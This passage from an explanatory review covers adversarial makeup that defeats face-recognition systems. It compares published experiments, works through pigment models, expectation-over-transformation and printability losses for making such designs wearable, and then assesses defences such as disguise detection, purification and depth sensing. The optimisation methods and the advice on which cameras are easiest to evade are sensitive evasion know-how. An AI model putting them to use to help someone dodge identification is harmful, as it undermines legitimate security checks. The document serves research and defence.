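| Guetta and colleagues | 20 | Black-box, with FaceNet as surrogate | Everyday makeup designed for each person | Recognised in 1.22% of frames, compared with 47.57% bare-faced |
| *Real-World Adversarial Examples involving Makeup Application* | One of eight colleagues | White-box | Full-face makeup designed for the wearer | Recognised as himself in 0% of frames in one test; other figures are contradictory |
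| An and colleagues | A few examples | White-box, or black-box with confidence scores | Skin tone, lipstick, contouring and eyebrows designed for each attacker and target | High confidence in the target, but no success rate |
| Borsukiewicz and colleagues | 20 | Mostly black-box, with ten models tested | The same bold chevrons for everyone | Matched in 80.2% of pairs, compared with 99.5% bare-faced |

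The studies by Guetta and Borsukiewicz and their colleagues are the easiest to compare, because each included 20 people and a random design as a control. They differ most obviously in how far bare faces scored above the recognition threshold. In the corridor, the typical score was close to the threshold, so a moderate drop was enough to prevent recognition. In the controlled photographs of 2026, the same drop would often have left the score above the threshold.

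If the similarity scores in each test follow a bell curve, the makeup in the corridor must have lowered the average score by roughly 2.2 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores vary, to reduce recognition from 47.57% to 1.22%. The chevrons must have lowered the average by about 1.7 standard deviations to reduce recognition from 99.5% to 80.2%.

The two effects are therefore much closer in size than the recognition rates suggest. By the same calculation, the chevrons would have reduced recognition in the corridor to about 4%, and the everyday makeup would have left about 65% of the pairs matching in the 2026 photographs.

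These estimates are crude because they combine results from different people and, in 2026, from ten models. The corridor scores also probably varied more than those from the controlled photographs, because participants moved towards or away from the cameras. If so, 2.2 standard deviations is a larger fall in similarity in the corridor than in the photographs, and the 2021 makeup had a bigger advantage than estimated.

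The design process is another likely reason. Guetta and colleagues kept adding makeup until it worked on each participant's photograph, while Borsukiewicz and colleagues gave everyone the same pattern. In the same rough calculation, random makeup lowered the corridor scores by about 0.4 standard deviations, so the personal designs had about six times the effect. In the 2026 study, random paint lowered the scores by about 0.9 standard deviations, and optimising the pattern nearly doubled that effect. A personal design can use features that matter for one face, but each new user has to repeat the search.

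The attacked model probably made a difference too. Guetta and colleagues tested a 100-layer version of ArcFace. The most similar network in the 2026 test, IResNet100, still matched 95.0% of the pairs with the chevrons. It was trained on a different dataset, which may have made it more robust, but the photographs it had to match were also much better. Neither team tested its makeup on the other's model, so the experiments don't show how much each difference mattered.

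For someone trying to avoid recognition, the type of camera may matter as much as the choice of makeup. Faces in surveillance footage are often small and seen at awkward angles, as in the corridor, so even a moderate disguise could prevent many matches. The 2026 results are probably a better guide to passport gates, where people stand still and face the camera in good light.

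## Could diffusion-generated makeup be worn?

It may be possible, but as of December 2026, nobody appears to have painted a diffusion model's adversarial makeup on a person, tested it in front of a camera, and published the results. The tests in *DiffAM* and *MASQUE* used only image files. Both papers present their results on commercial services as evidence about the real world, but the researchers sent those services edited photographs. Wang and colleagues list five physical makeup attacks up to 2024, and none uses a diffusion model.

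The closest experiments each lack one part of the process. An and colleagues had cosmetology students paint generated makeup, but the designs came from a GAN rather than a diffusion model. Borsukiewicz and colleagues painted stripes and chevrons on 20 people, and used an image generator only to preview the patterns on faces. Whether diffusion-generated makeup would work on skin depends on how much of the edit a person could paint, and how much of the painted design would survive wear, lighting and the camera.

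### What pigment can change

A simple model of makeup treats it as a partly transparent layer over the skin:

observed colour = light × [(1 − a) × skin + a × pigment]

Here a is the opacity of the makeup, from 0 for bare skin to 1 for full coverage. The equation applies separately to red, green and blue, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose someone with lips of (0.80, 0.60, 0.50) applies a red lipstick of (0.70, 0.10, 0.15) at an opacity of 0.6. In white light, the result is (0.74, 0.30, 0.29). On darker lips of (0.40, 0.26, 0.20), the same lipstick gives (0.58, 0.16, 0.17). A design therefore has to specify the colour on a particular wearer as well as the product.

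Makeup with opacity a changes the observed colour by light × a × (pigment − skin), so thin makeup can't change a colour very much. If the skin has a brightness of 0.60 and the available cosmetics range from 0.05 to 0.90, makeup with an opacity of 0.4 can produce any brightness from 0.38 to 0.72, but not an edit that needs 0.85. Raising the opacity to 0.8 extends the range to between 0.16 and 0.84, but makeup that thick hides the skin's texture and starts to look like face paint.

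The model leaves out gloss and shimmer, which brighten and fade as the head turns. This matters for a design such as the "shimmery gold eyeshadow" in one of *MASQUE*'s examples, because a single photograph can't show how the eyeshadow should look from other angles.

Pigment also can't change bone structure, the shape of the eyes or the background, though it can imitate some changes of shape. Lip liner can extend the lips by a millimetre or two. A diffusion model can draw a narrower nose, while contouring can only make the nose look narrower by darkening its sides. The painted shadow stays where it is when the light moves, so the illusion works best under the lighting it was designed for.

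### Ordinary makeup programs already alter the face

Diffusion models often make such changes even when nobody is trying to fool a recognition model. In *MakeupMirror*, Andreou, Martínez-González and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Amazon because shoppers who try on makeup virtually expect to see their own face. They found that Stable-Makeup, a leading diffusion program for makeup transfer, tended to change lip thickness and the shape of the eyes and nose. It also copied the skin tone from the reference photograph.

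MakeupMirror adds several constraints to Stable-Makeup. It gives the diffusion model a depth map and an edge map of the original photograph to help keep the face's shape and outlines. It also applies makeup more weakly to the skin than to the lips and eyes, and weakens it further if the two people have very different skin tones.

The researchers tested both programs on 2,000 pairs of photographs from each of three datasets. They used a version of FaceNet to compare each face before and after the transfer, and measured changes in skin tone on the ten-point Monk scale:

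| Dataset | Face similarity, Stable-Makeup | Face similarity, MakeupMirror | Skin tone change, Stable-Makeup | Skin tone change, MakeupMirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPM-Real | 0.523 | 0.886 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Makeup Wild | 0.590 | 0.893 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| MakeupSelfies | 0.487 | 0.867 | 1.13 | 0.43 |

A further test on MakeupSelfies roughly shows where the similarity was lost. Stable-Makeup lowered the similarity by 0.513 from a perfect score of 1. The depth and edge maps recovered 0.177 of this, about a third. That third was probably lost mostly to changes of shape that no cosmetic could reproduce. The skin controls recovered another 0.203. Foundation could reproduce part of that change, though it would have to match the neck and ears to look natural. The remaining quarter of the loss may come from visible makeup, but compressing and rebuilding the photograph probably contributes too.

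The constraints weakened the makeup only slightly around the eyes and mouth, where similarity to the reference makeup fell from 0.583 to 0.563. Over the whole face, it fell from 0.627 to 0.452. Andreou and colleagues suspect that oversaturated makeup and copied skin tone partly explain the higher whole-face score, but weaker foundation and blush would also lower it. Beauty experts checked about 2,000 of MakeupMirror's pictures for defects, such as duplicated eyebrows or altered skin tone, and passed 94% of them.

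Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Supervised Makeup Transfer with a Curated Dataset*, where they write that face shape and skin tone often become entangled with the colours and textures of makeup. They trained a program to encode identity and makeup separately, and asked 50 people to compare its results with Stable-Makeup's. Their program won 82% of the votes for preserving identity and 65% of the votes for makeup.

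Training data may be one cause. Photographs of the same person with and without a particular makeup style are rare, so developers often use a general image editor to create the missing examples. In *Anchoring on Reality*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that a makeup program trained on such pictures inherits their faults, including altered identities and unwanted changes to the background. They start with artificial examples, then train their program mainly to reconstruct real photographs of makeup, keeping the artificial ones as a weaker guide to where the makeup goes.

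None of these programs is designed to lower the similarity score. An adversarial program is, so it is more likely to keep a change of shape that helps the attack. DiffAM and MASQUE may still alter faces less than Stable-Makeup, which generates each picture from pure noise, because DiffAM adds only a little noise to the photograph and MASQUE confines its edit to a chosen region. But a mask around the lips controls only where the picture changes, so MASQUE could still redraw the lips instead of recolouring them.

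### From the design to the recognition model

Even a design made entirely of paintable colours can lose some of its effect when worn. Wang and colleagues describe a physical attack as a process in which a digital design becomes a physical object and a camera then captures that object as pixels.

Painting introduces errors in position and colour. If an aligned crop of 112 by 112 pixels covers about 16 centimetres of the face, each pixel represents roughly 1.4 millimetres, so a brush that slips by 3 millimetres moves an edge by about two pixels. Makeup also smudges and wears off. If its opacity falls from 0.6 to 0.4, every colour change shrinks by a third under the pigment model.

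The scene and the camera alter the picture further. A turned head hides part of the design and stretches or compresses the rest. In the pigment model, a brighter lamp brightens painted and bare skin in the same proportion, so their relative contrast stays the same until the picture overexposes. Mixed lighting can be worse, because a coloured lamp on one side of the face changes the two halves differently. The camera may also correct the colours, smooth away noise and compress the file, and it records less detail from a distance.

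Small losses in the makeup's effect matter because the match threshold is fixed. Suppose two photographs of the same person have a similarity of 0.70 and the threshold is 0.30. Digital makeup that lowers the similarity to 0.20 evades recognition. If real makeup achieves only three quarters of that reduction, the similarity falls by 0.375 instead of 0.50, to 0.325, and the system still recognises the wearer.

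The share of the digital shift that paint must deliver depends on how far the digital score was below the threshold:

| Similarity with digital makeup | Similarity if paint delivers three quarters of the shift | Share of the shift needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.363 | 89% |
| 0.20 | 0.325 | 80% |
| 0.10 | 0.250 | 67% |
| 0.00 | 0.175 | 57% |

All four designs count as successes in a digital test, but only the last two would survive a loss of one quarter.

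### Designing makeup that tolerates errors

The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises a design for many random versions of the picture instead of one. In each round, the program might rotate the face, dim the light, shift the colours or move the makeup slightly. It then changes the design p to reduce the average attack loss over N such transformations tᵢ:

L_EOT = (1/N) · Σ L_adv(tᵢ(x, p))

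Here x is the photograph. Suppose one design gives a similarity of 0.10 in the original picture, 0.34 under a warm lamp and 0.37 with the head turned, while another gives 0.22, 0.24 and 0.26. Ordinary optimisation selects the first because its similarity is lower in the original picture. EOT selects the second because its average similarity is lower, at 0.24 compared with 0.27. With a threshold of 0.30, the second design works in all three pictures and the first in only one, although the second is a weaker attack under ideal conditions.

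Random transformations help attacks withstand resizing, according to digital tests by Parlayıcı and colleagues. DI-FGSM is a noise attack that randomly rescales the picture during optimisation. Switching from whole photographs to aligned faces changed its similarity scores by at most 0.011 at every strength tested. For MI-FGSM, which has no random rescaling, the scores rose by about 0.03. But rescaling is much easier to simulate than paint on a moving face. Borsukiewicz and colleagues note that researchers have mostly used EOT for flat, rigid stickers, which fit a curved, moving face badly.

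Wang and colleagues don't list EOT for any of the five makeup attacks in their survey, and *DiffAM* and *MASQUE* compute their attack losses on the finished picture without random transformations. Both programs should be able to add them, but each round would need more calculations. The transformations could also favour larger or bolder areas of colour, because faint details are the most likely to disappear, so the makeup might look less natural.

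A penalty for unprintable colours deals with the limited choice of pigments. The usual version compares the colour c of each pixel with every colour q in a palette and multiplies the differences:

L_print = Σ_pixels Π_q |c − q|

If c matches any colour in the palette, one of the differences is 0, so the product is 0. For example, with a palette of three greys, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a pixel of 0.5 scores 0, a pixel of 0.35 scores about 0.01 and a white pixel scores 0.08. For makeup, the palette should come from photographs of the cosmetics on the wearer's own skin, because the camera records a different colour from the one in the tube.

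In simulations, Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested how much a limited palette weakens an attack. They optimised patterns on four recognition models, with and without colour restrictions, and tested each pattern on all four. Averaged over all combinations, the restrictions raised recognition accuracy from 0.47 to 0.69 for chevrons and from 0.58 to 0.72 for stripes. The models' accuracy on bare faces was about 0.98, so the restrictions removed roughly two fifths of the effect. The researchers call this a slight reduction, which seems too mild. However, the search for unrestricted patterns sometimes got stuck on a mediocre design, so restricting the colours doesn't always weaken the attack. In the later test with an image generator, one restricted pattern did better than two unrestricted ones.

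Restricting the colours to ordinary cosmetics should also make the makeup look more natural. The attacker can then choose between a stronger attack and more realistic makeup, whereas colours that nobody can mix strengthen the attack only in digital images.

Two of the five makeup attacks in Wang and colleagues' survey, including the CycleGAN attack from 2021, blur the makeup during optimisation to allow for imprecise edges. A related method, total variation loss, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

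L_TV = Σ √[(p_{i,j} − p_{i,j+1})² + (p_{i,j} − p_{i+1,j})²]

An area of even colour has a loss of 0, while a fine checkerboard has a high loss. Both techniques remove details that a digital attack could use, but a brush couldn't reproduce many of them anyway. Soft edges suit eye shadow and blush but look wrong on eyeliner and many lipsticks, so a program should blur each cosmetic differently.

The most drastic remedy is to describe the design with only a few numbers, which makes it easier to reproduce but leaves fewer ways to fool the model. A painter can copy Borsukiewicz and colleagues' patterns by measuring the width and angle of the stripes and matching their colours. By contrast, Stable Diffusion's latent for a 512 by 512 pixel picture contains 16,384 numbers, and a small change to any of them may affect the attack.

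Instead of drawing bold stripes, a program could choose the shade and opacity of a lipstick, an eye shadow and a blush, plus a few positions and widths, and render them on an otherwise unchanged photograph. The result would probably look much more like ordinary makeup than chevrons do, but the program would have less freedom than with a diffusion edit or a bold pattern. The diffusion model could still help by discouraging combinations that look odd.

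### How to test it

An experiment could separate errors caused by the limits of pigment from errors introduced during painting and photography. Researchers would photograph a volunteer's bare face and run the diffusion program on the picture. They would then use the pigment model, with cosmetics measured on the volunteer's skin, to find the closest achievable colour at each point where people wear makeup. They would restore the original pixels everywhere else.

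If the program has moved the edge of a nostril, filtering by comparing the two pictures pixel by pixel could wrongly count the new edge as dark makeup. The researchers should therefore limit the paintable areas, smooth the colours to the width of a brush and have a makeup artist check that the result is feasible.

They would then score the filtered picture, paint the same design on the volunteer and photograph it. Each picture should go through the same alignment and face the same calibrated thresholds, with a different photograph of the volunteer for comparison. The results might look like this invented example:

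| Picture | Similarity to another photograph of the volunteer |
|---|---|
| Bare face | 0.70 |
| Full diffusion edit | 0.20 |
| Paintable part of the edit | 0.42 |
| Real makeup | 0.48 |

The real makeup scored 0.28 lower than the digital version. The score fell by 0.22 when the researchers removed the changes that pigment couldn't produce, and by only another 0.06 during painting and photography. More careful painting would therefore hardly help, and the program would need stricter limits on what it may change. If the filtered picture had instead scored 0.24, most of the loss would have come from painting and photography, and EOT or a simpler design would be a better remedy.

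The experiment would also need a second photograph of the bare face, to measure how much scores vary without makeup, and a photograph of the face wearing random makeup of similar colours and coverage. Photographs under other lights, from other angles and after a few hours of wear would show which losses matter most.

A poor score for the filtered picture wouldn't rule out wearable makeup. The optimisation that produced the design could also change the shape of the face, and the best colours for an altered face may not be the best for the real one. The researchers should therefore rerun the optimisation with the pigment limits built in, then paint the new design too.

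## Who would notice the makeup, and how can a system resist it?

Three kinds of observer might notice adversarial makeup. Friends see a posted photograph and mostly care whether it looks good and resembles the person. A guard sees a real face from a metre or two away, can ask questions, and often has a passport to compare it to. Software at a gate or in a phone checks whether the person in front of the camera is wearing a disguise. Makeup that gets past one observer can fail with another. For example, painted chevrons might confuse the software at an airport but would alarm the guard.

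### What the image scores leave out

None of the four usual image scores measures how any of these observers would react. FID describes a whole set of pictures, so it can't show whether one face looks odd. The other three require the original photograph, which a guard or a follower has never seen. They also hardly change when a face has a small blotch that no cosmetic could explain.

The methods also rank differently depending on the score used. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (Salar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of altering faces. TIP-IM, which adds visible noise, had the second-best PSNR and SSIM but the worst FID. The paper's own method had a better FID than DiffAM (15.3 against 26.1) but a worse SSIM (0.839 against 0.886).

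Wang and colleagues found no widely accepted measure of how inconspicuous a disguise is in physical attacks. Most papers in their survey either skip the question or rely on the researchers' own impressions. The survey suggests having AI models that can interpret pictures rate the disguises. This would be cheap and repeatable, but somebody would first have to compare the models' ratings with the judgments of real guards.

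### What user studies have measured

The papers on DiffAM and MASQUE judge how the makeup looks mainly by scores and example pictures, as Salar and colleagues do for their altered faces. The most informative user studies tested other kinds of alteration.

The largest of the user studies, in *AuraMask*, had 630 online participants in two rounds. Each participant saw a photograph next to a second copy and rated how acceptable the change was. The second copy was unaltered, altered by one of the noise-based privacy tools Fawkes and LowKey, or altered by one of four filters that imitate Instagram's. LowKey's pictures scored as most similar to the originals, yet participants rated them among the least acceptable. A black-and-white filter called Moon changed the pictures most, but participants rated it the most acceptable and chose it most often for their own photographs.

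However, the filters in this study were trained against ArcFace alone and gave little protection against other models. ArcFace matched only 0.8% of the Moon pictures to their originals, but FaceNet still matched 87.4%. A stronger version of Moon, trained against two models, reduced FaceNet's matches to 9.6%. The stronger filters could change the shape of the nose or leave ghostly shapes around the person, so the researchers didn't show them to participants. Participants accepted an obvious change from the weaker filters, but we don't know whether they would accept the stronger ones. They also rated photographs of strangers, and may be fussier about their own.

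*Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) measured whether people can spot altered faces. For each attack, 110 online workers judged 100 pictures, with 11 workers per picture, and the majority answer counted. As the researchers raised the limit on one kind of noise from 10 to 25, the attack's success rate rose from 76% to 100%. The share of pictures the workers judged correctly rose from 47% to 68%, though not at every step. Unlike casual viewers, the workers had seen an example of a heavily altered face and were looking for alterations. Makeup also raises a different question, because viewers can see the makeup and only have to decide whether it looks normal.

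Studies of ordinary makeup transfer don't address that question either. For *MagicMakeup* (2026), 100 people compared the results of five programs on 30 pairs of photographs and chose MagicMakeup's as the best for identity and makeup in 77.4% of cases. Wei and colleagues collected 864 ratings of makeup similarity, identity and image quality from 21 people, of whom 15 were AI or computer vision researchers and only six were familiar with cosmetics.

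A better test would show guards some people in adversarial makeup and others in ordinary makeup of similar colours and coverage. If guards stopped 12% of the people in adversarial makeup and 10% of those in ordinary makeup, the adversarial design would account for only 2 percentage points of the 12%. The guards shouldn't know the study is about makeup, since that would change what they notice.

### How strong can the makeup be?

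Stronger attacks usually change the face more visibly. Salar and colleagues observe that makeup programs protect better when they cover more of the face or deepen the makeup in one area, but that both changes make the picture worse. Their own method, which adds no makeup, has a similar trade-off. When they gave it more freedom to alter the face, its success rate against MobileFace rose from 91.6% to 93.4%, but FID worsened from 12.7 to 15.7. In *MASQUE*, more rounds of adversarial adjustment also improved dodging but lowered image quality.

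Deepening the colour may be one of the less useful ways to make the makeup more effective. Deeper colour made little difference in MASQUE's examples, and in the corridor experiment by Guetta and colleagues, random makeup of similar intensity was far less effective than the adversarial design. For someone who wants to stay inconspicuous, improving the placement is therefore probably a better first step.

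*Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (Rathgeb, Drozdowski and Busch, 2020) distinguishes between light and heavy makeup. Light makeup stays close to the natural colours of the skin, lips and eyes, so people don't easily notice it. Heavy makeup is plainly visible, and the paper cites evidence that it makes faces harder for people to recognise. A guard checking a passport may therefore look longer at a heavily made-up face.

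Whether makeup looks ordinary also depends on who wears it and where. Rathgeb and colleagues point out that cosmetics are socially acceptable in much of the world and part of many women's daily routine. A guard would therefore have almost no reason to suspect a woman wearing red lipstick in an airport queue. The same lipstick on a man would attract attention in many countries, and in some communities any visible makeup would stand out on anyone. Guetta and colleagues' everyday colours worked against cameras on men as well as women, but that result doesn't show what a guard would have thought of the men.

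The bold patterns of Borsukiewicz and colleagues would hardly stand out at a carnival or a football match but would be alarming in a bank. AuraMask argues that an attractive filter gives its user deniability, because the user can credibly claim to like how it looks. Someone wearing ordinary makeup, or face paint at a carnival, can make the same claim.

### Software that looks for disguises

Presentation attack detection is software that checks whether somebody has disguised or faked the face in front of the camera. The international standard for testing it, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines two error rates:

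APCER = attacks that the software accepts as genuine / all attacks of that type

BPCER = genuine users whom the software flags as attackers / all genuine users

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate, and BPCER for bona fide presentation classification error rate. The software gives each face a score and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold set by the operator. Lowering the threshold catches more attackers but also flags more genuine users.

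Most presentation attacks use something that an honest person would never present to a camera, such as a printed photograph or a silicone mask. Makeup is harder to deal with because most people who wear it are innocent, so detecting makeup isn't enough to identify an attack. Rathgeb and colleagues mention a 2019 detector for makeup that makes people look older. It also did well on datasets of ordinary beauty makeup, so it may respond to makeup in general.

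They first measured how dangerous skilled makeup is when it is designed without any computation, using pictures from YouTube tutorials in which people made themselves up to look like someone else. A commercial recognition system accepted 17.1% of these faces as the target at a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 1%, 6.3% at 0.1% and 2.1% at 0.01%.

Their detector compares the photograph from the camera with a trusted photograph of the person whom the user claims to be. It subtracts one embedding from the other:

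d = f(camera) − f(enrolled)

A classifier then learns which patterns in these 512 differences indicate an attack. There were too few real attacks to train it, so the researchers made 3,290 artificial ones. Software warped each face towards the target's shape, and a GAN copied the target's makeup onto it. The table compares this detector with simpler ones. The equal error rate is the error rate when the detector is set so that APCER and BPCER are equal.

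| What the detector examines | Equal error rate | BPCER when APCER is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace embedding of the camera photograph alone | 38.8% | 83.7% |
| Skin texture in both photographs | 33.8% | 93.6% |
| Estimated depth in both photographs | 21.9% | 41.4% |
| Positions of facial landmarks in both photographs | 16.4% | 23.7% |
| FaceNet embeddings of both photographs | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| ArcFace embeddings of both photographs | 0.7% | 0.4% |

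With only the camera photograph, the detector wasn't much better than guessing. With a second photograph and ArcFace, it made very few mistakes.

This success may not carry over to adversarial makeup. The tutorial makeup mostly left a large difference for the detector to find. On the commercial system, made-up faces had an average score of 0.168 with their targets, compared with 0.945 for two photographs of the same person and 0.057 for strangers. Impersonation makeup made by an algorithm is optimised to shrink exactly this difference. For embeddings scaled to a length of 1:

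‖f(camera) − f(enrolled)‖² = 2 − 2 · cos(f(camera), f(enrolled))

Raising the cosine similarity from 0.2 to 0.7 cuts the squared distance from 1.6 to 0.6, so the pair looks much more like a genuine one. The classifier might still detect a suspicious pattern in the remaining difference, but an attacker who knew about the classifier could add its score to the attack loss. Rathgeb and colleagues did not test adversarial makeup or an attacker who knew about the detector.

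The detector also needs a claimed identity. A passport gate or a phone has one, but a street camera that searches a watchlist has no claimed identity, and so no particular photograph to compare the face with. The method therefore can't detect someone in a crowd who is using makeup to avoid recognition.

Much of the newer work that Wang and colleagues describe targets patches. SentiNet, for example, cuts out the part of the picture that most influences the model's decision and pastes it onto other pictures. If the pasted part misleads the model there too, SentiNet reports an attack. This might catch adversarial lipstick, but makeup that spreads its effect over the eyes, cheeks and mouth leaves no single part to cut out. Another detector, UniFAD, learns to recognise adversarial changes, digital manipulation and physical disguises together.

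### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 3,000 travellers in makeup pass through an airport, and five of them are attackers. A detector with an APCER of 10% and a BPCER of 5% would catch four or five of the attackers. It would also flag 5% of the 2,995 innocent travellers, or about 150 people. The share of alarms that are right is:

4.5 / (4.5 + 150) ≈ 3%

Catching every attacker would hardly improve this figure, because false alarms would still outnumber attackers by 30 to 1. Flagging fewer innocent people helps much more. At the ArcFace detector's BPCER of 0.36%, about 11 innocent travellers would set off an alarm, compared with about 2,500 for the detector that sees only the camera photograph, and 29% of the ArcFace detector's alarms would be right. Its BPCER is probably optimistic for an airport, because some genuine pairs in the test were unusually alike.

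An alarm that is right 3% of the time still carries some information, since only 0.17% of the travellers in makeup are attackers. It could justify a second photograph or a closer look at the passport, but not an arrest. At two minutes per check, the 150 or so alarms would take an officer about five hours. Only people who wear makeup would be delayed, and in many countries they are mostly women. After dozens of false alarms, the officer might also let a real attacker through.

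### Cleaning the picture

A system can also try to recognise the person despite the makeup. Its chances depend partly on which side can adapt last. People who post altered photographs can't change the copies that others have already saved, while the operator of a recognition system can try new defences on them for years. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed protective alterations, including several makeup programs, and found that researchers had tested most of the protections only against opponents who adapt little or not at all. Someone wearing makeup on their skin can adapt last by changing the design before each outing, though they usually won't learn whether it worked.

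Purification is meant to remove the attack from a picture before the recognition model processes it. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes DiffPure as the standard version for images. Liu and colleagues had previously tried it on DiffProtect. DiffPure adds noise that masks faint changes, then uses a diffusion model to fill in what a natural photograph would probably contain.

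A rough calculation suggests that adding random noise to a picture and then removing it with a diffusion model should work better against adversarial noise than against makeup. With Ho and colleagues' settings, a picture at step 100 consists of 0.95 times the original plus 0.32 times the random noise. A change of 16 levels out of 255 is about 0.125 on the model's scale from −1 to 1, so it shrinks to 0.12. At a single pixel, that is less than half the typical size of the random noise. But lipstick can shift 400 neighbouring pixels in the same direction, and over that area the random noise averages out to about 0.32 / √400 = 0.016, less than a seventh of the lipstick's effect. The diffusion model has also seen many faces in lipstick during training, so it is unlikely to remove it. Adding much more noise would hide the lipstick, but also the details that distinguish one person from another.

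There is little direct evidence on adversarial makeup. In the closest test, DiffAM's makeup remover failed to restore recognition for most of MASQUE's images, even though MASQUE was not designed with the remover in mind. MASQUE leaves a fuller evaluation against opponents who adapt to future work.

Most other tests of purification used noise. In *Iterative Window Mean Filter*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) combined a simple averaging filter with a diffusion model to clean pictures for face authentication, and they report better results than with DiffPure. They designed the method for inconspicuous changes, and warn that existing defences often do badly against attackers who adapt.

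Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Invertible Threat*, tested Chameleon, a privacy tool that adds a personal mask of faint changes to a user's photographs. DiffPure weakened its protection, and a program trained specifically to reverse the changes weakened it more. The researchers then trained their own protection against a restoration program, alternating between training the program to restore the face and training the protection to make restoration harder. The new protection resisted the restoration methods in their tests better, but it might not resist a new one.

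*AEGIS* (2025) reports a similar pattern for protected 3D avatars. A recognition model still verified 4.8% of them on average across 49 kinds of image processing, but 15.0% after a full sequence of cleaning steps.

Salar and colleagues say their method weakens diffusion purification, by which they mean a problem inside the attacker's own program. A diffusion model that generates an altered face tends to treat the adversarial changes as noise and smooth them away. Their method helps the model keep fine detail, including those changes. It reached an average success rate of 79.2%, slightly above DiffAM's 77.9%.

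To imitate an opponent who adapts, the researchers blurred the finished pictures. On CelebA-HQ, the strongest blur lowered the attack's average success rate only from 76.8% to 74.4%. But blurring is a mild test, since recognition software already loses fine detail when it shrinks the face. The researchers didn't run the pictures through a separate diffusion purifier, and the faces had no added makeup, so the results don't show whether adversarial makeup would survive DiffPure.

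### Training and extra photographs

An operator can also train the recognition model on attacked faces labelled with the right names. Wang and colleagues describe one such method, which places adversarial rectangles over training pictures and made models more resistant to adversarial glasses. However, this kind of training can make a model less accurate on ordinary photographs, as it did in *Face-Off* (2020), which tested noise.

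*Protego* (2025), another privacy tool that doesn't use makeup, argues that retraining on protected photographs may weaken the protection but is impractical for a large search engine, because somebody has to label the photographs by hand. This objection is weaker for makeup programs with public code, such as DiffAM and MASQUE, because an operator could add the makeup itself to photographs that are already labeled. Attackers could respond by using similarly trained models as surrogates. None of these three sources reports training a model on adversarial makeup or testing it against makeup designed to beat that training.

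Storing several photographs of each person is simpler. If the system uses the best match, a dodger has to push every score below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.30, the system would still identify a wearer who scored 0.18, 0.22 and 0.33. But the extra comparisons create more chances for a false match. If each has a FAR of 1% and the errors are independent, a system making three comparisons wrongly accepts 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3% of strangers, so the operator would have to raise the threshold.

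Impersonation requires a different rule. Suppose an attacker scores 0.34, 0.25 and 0.21 against three photographs of the target. The best score passes the threshold, but the average of 0.27 doesn't. A passport gate might therefore use the average, while a watchlist might use the best match.

In Guetta and colleagues' corridor experiment, storing two photographs of each person wasn't enough to defeat the makeup. Extra photographs may help more if one of them shows similar makeup. The AuraMask researchers found that recognition improved when both photographs had the same protective filter, while a mixture of filters preserved more of the protection. Similarly, a wearer who knows which photographs the system has stored could switch to a new makeup style.

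### Depth and infrared

Makeup changes the colour of a face but not its shape, so a depth sensor should be harder to fool. A sensor that only checks for fakes would reject a flat photograph but accept a face wearing makeup, because the face is real. To help against makeup, the system has to compare the measured shape with a stored one. It could then reject an impersonator whose nose is the wrong shape, and still recognise someone whose makeup hides their identity from an ordinary camera. Estimating depth from a normal photograph is a poor substitute, with a 21.9% error rate in Rathgeb and colleagues' comparison.

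Sensors that measure how a surface reflects light beyond the visible range can distinguish skin from most artificial materials. Rathgeb and colleagues cite evidence that these sensors reliably detect silicone masks. Thin makeup may be harder to detect because skin shows through it, and detecting it wouldn't show that the wearer is an attacker.

These sensors suit phones and passport gates better than streets. Wang and colleagues note that many cameras have filters that block infrared light, and a watchlist made from ordinary photographs contains no depth measurements.

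The evidence on makeup is also thin. Borsukiewicz and colleagues' volunteers reported Face ID failures with face paint, which show that it can lock owners out of their phones but not that it could let anyone else in. For attackers who prepare for such checks, they cite AT3D, which uses 3D-printed shapes worn on the face and can get past both recognition and anti-spoofing software. The shapes have to fit the face precisely, and a guard would probably notice them much sooner than lipstick.
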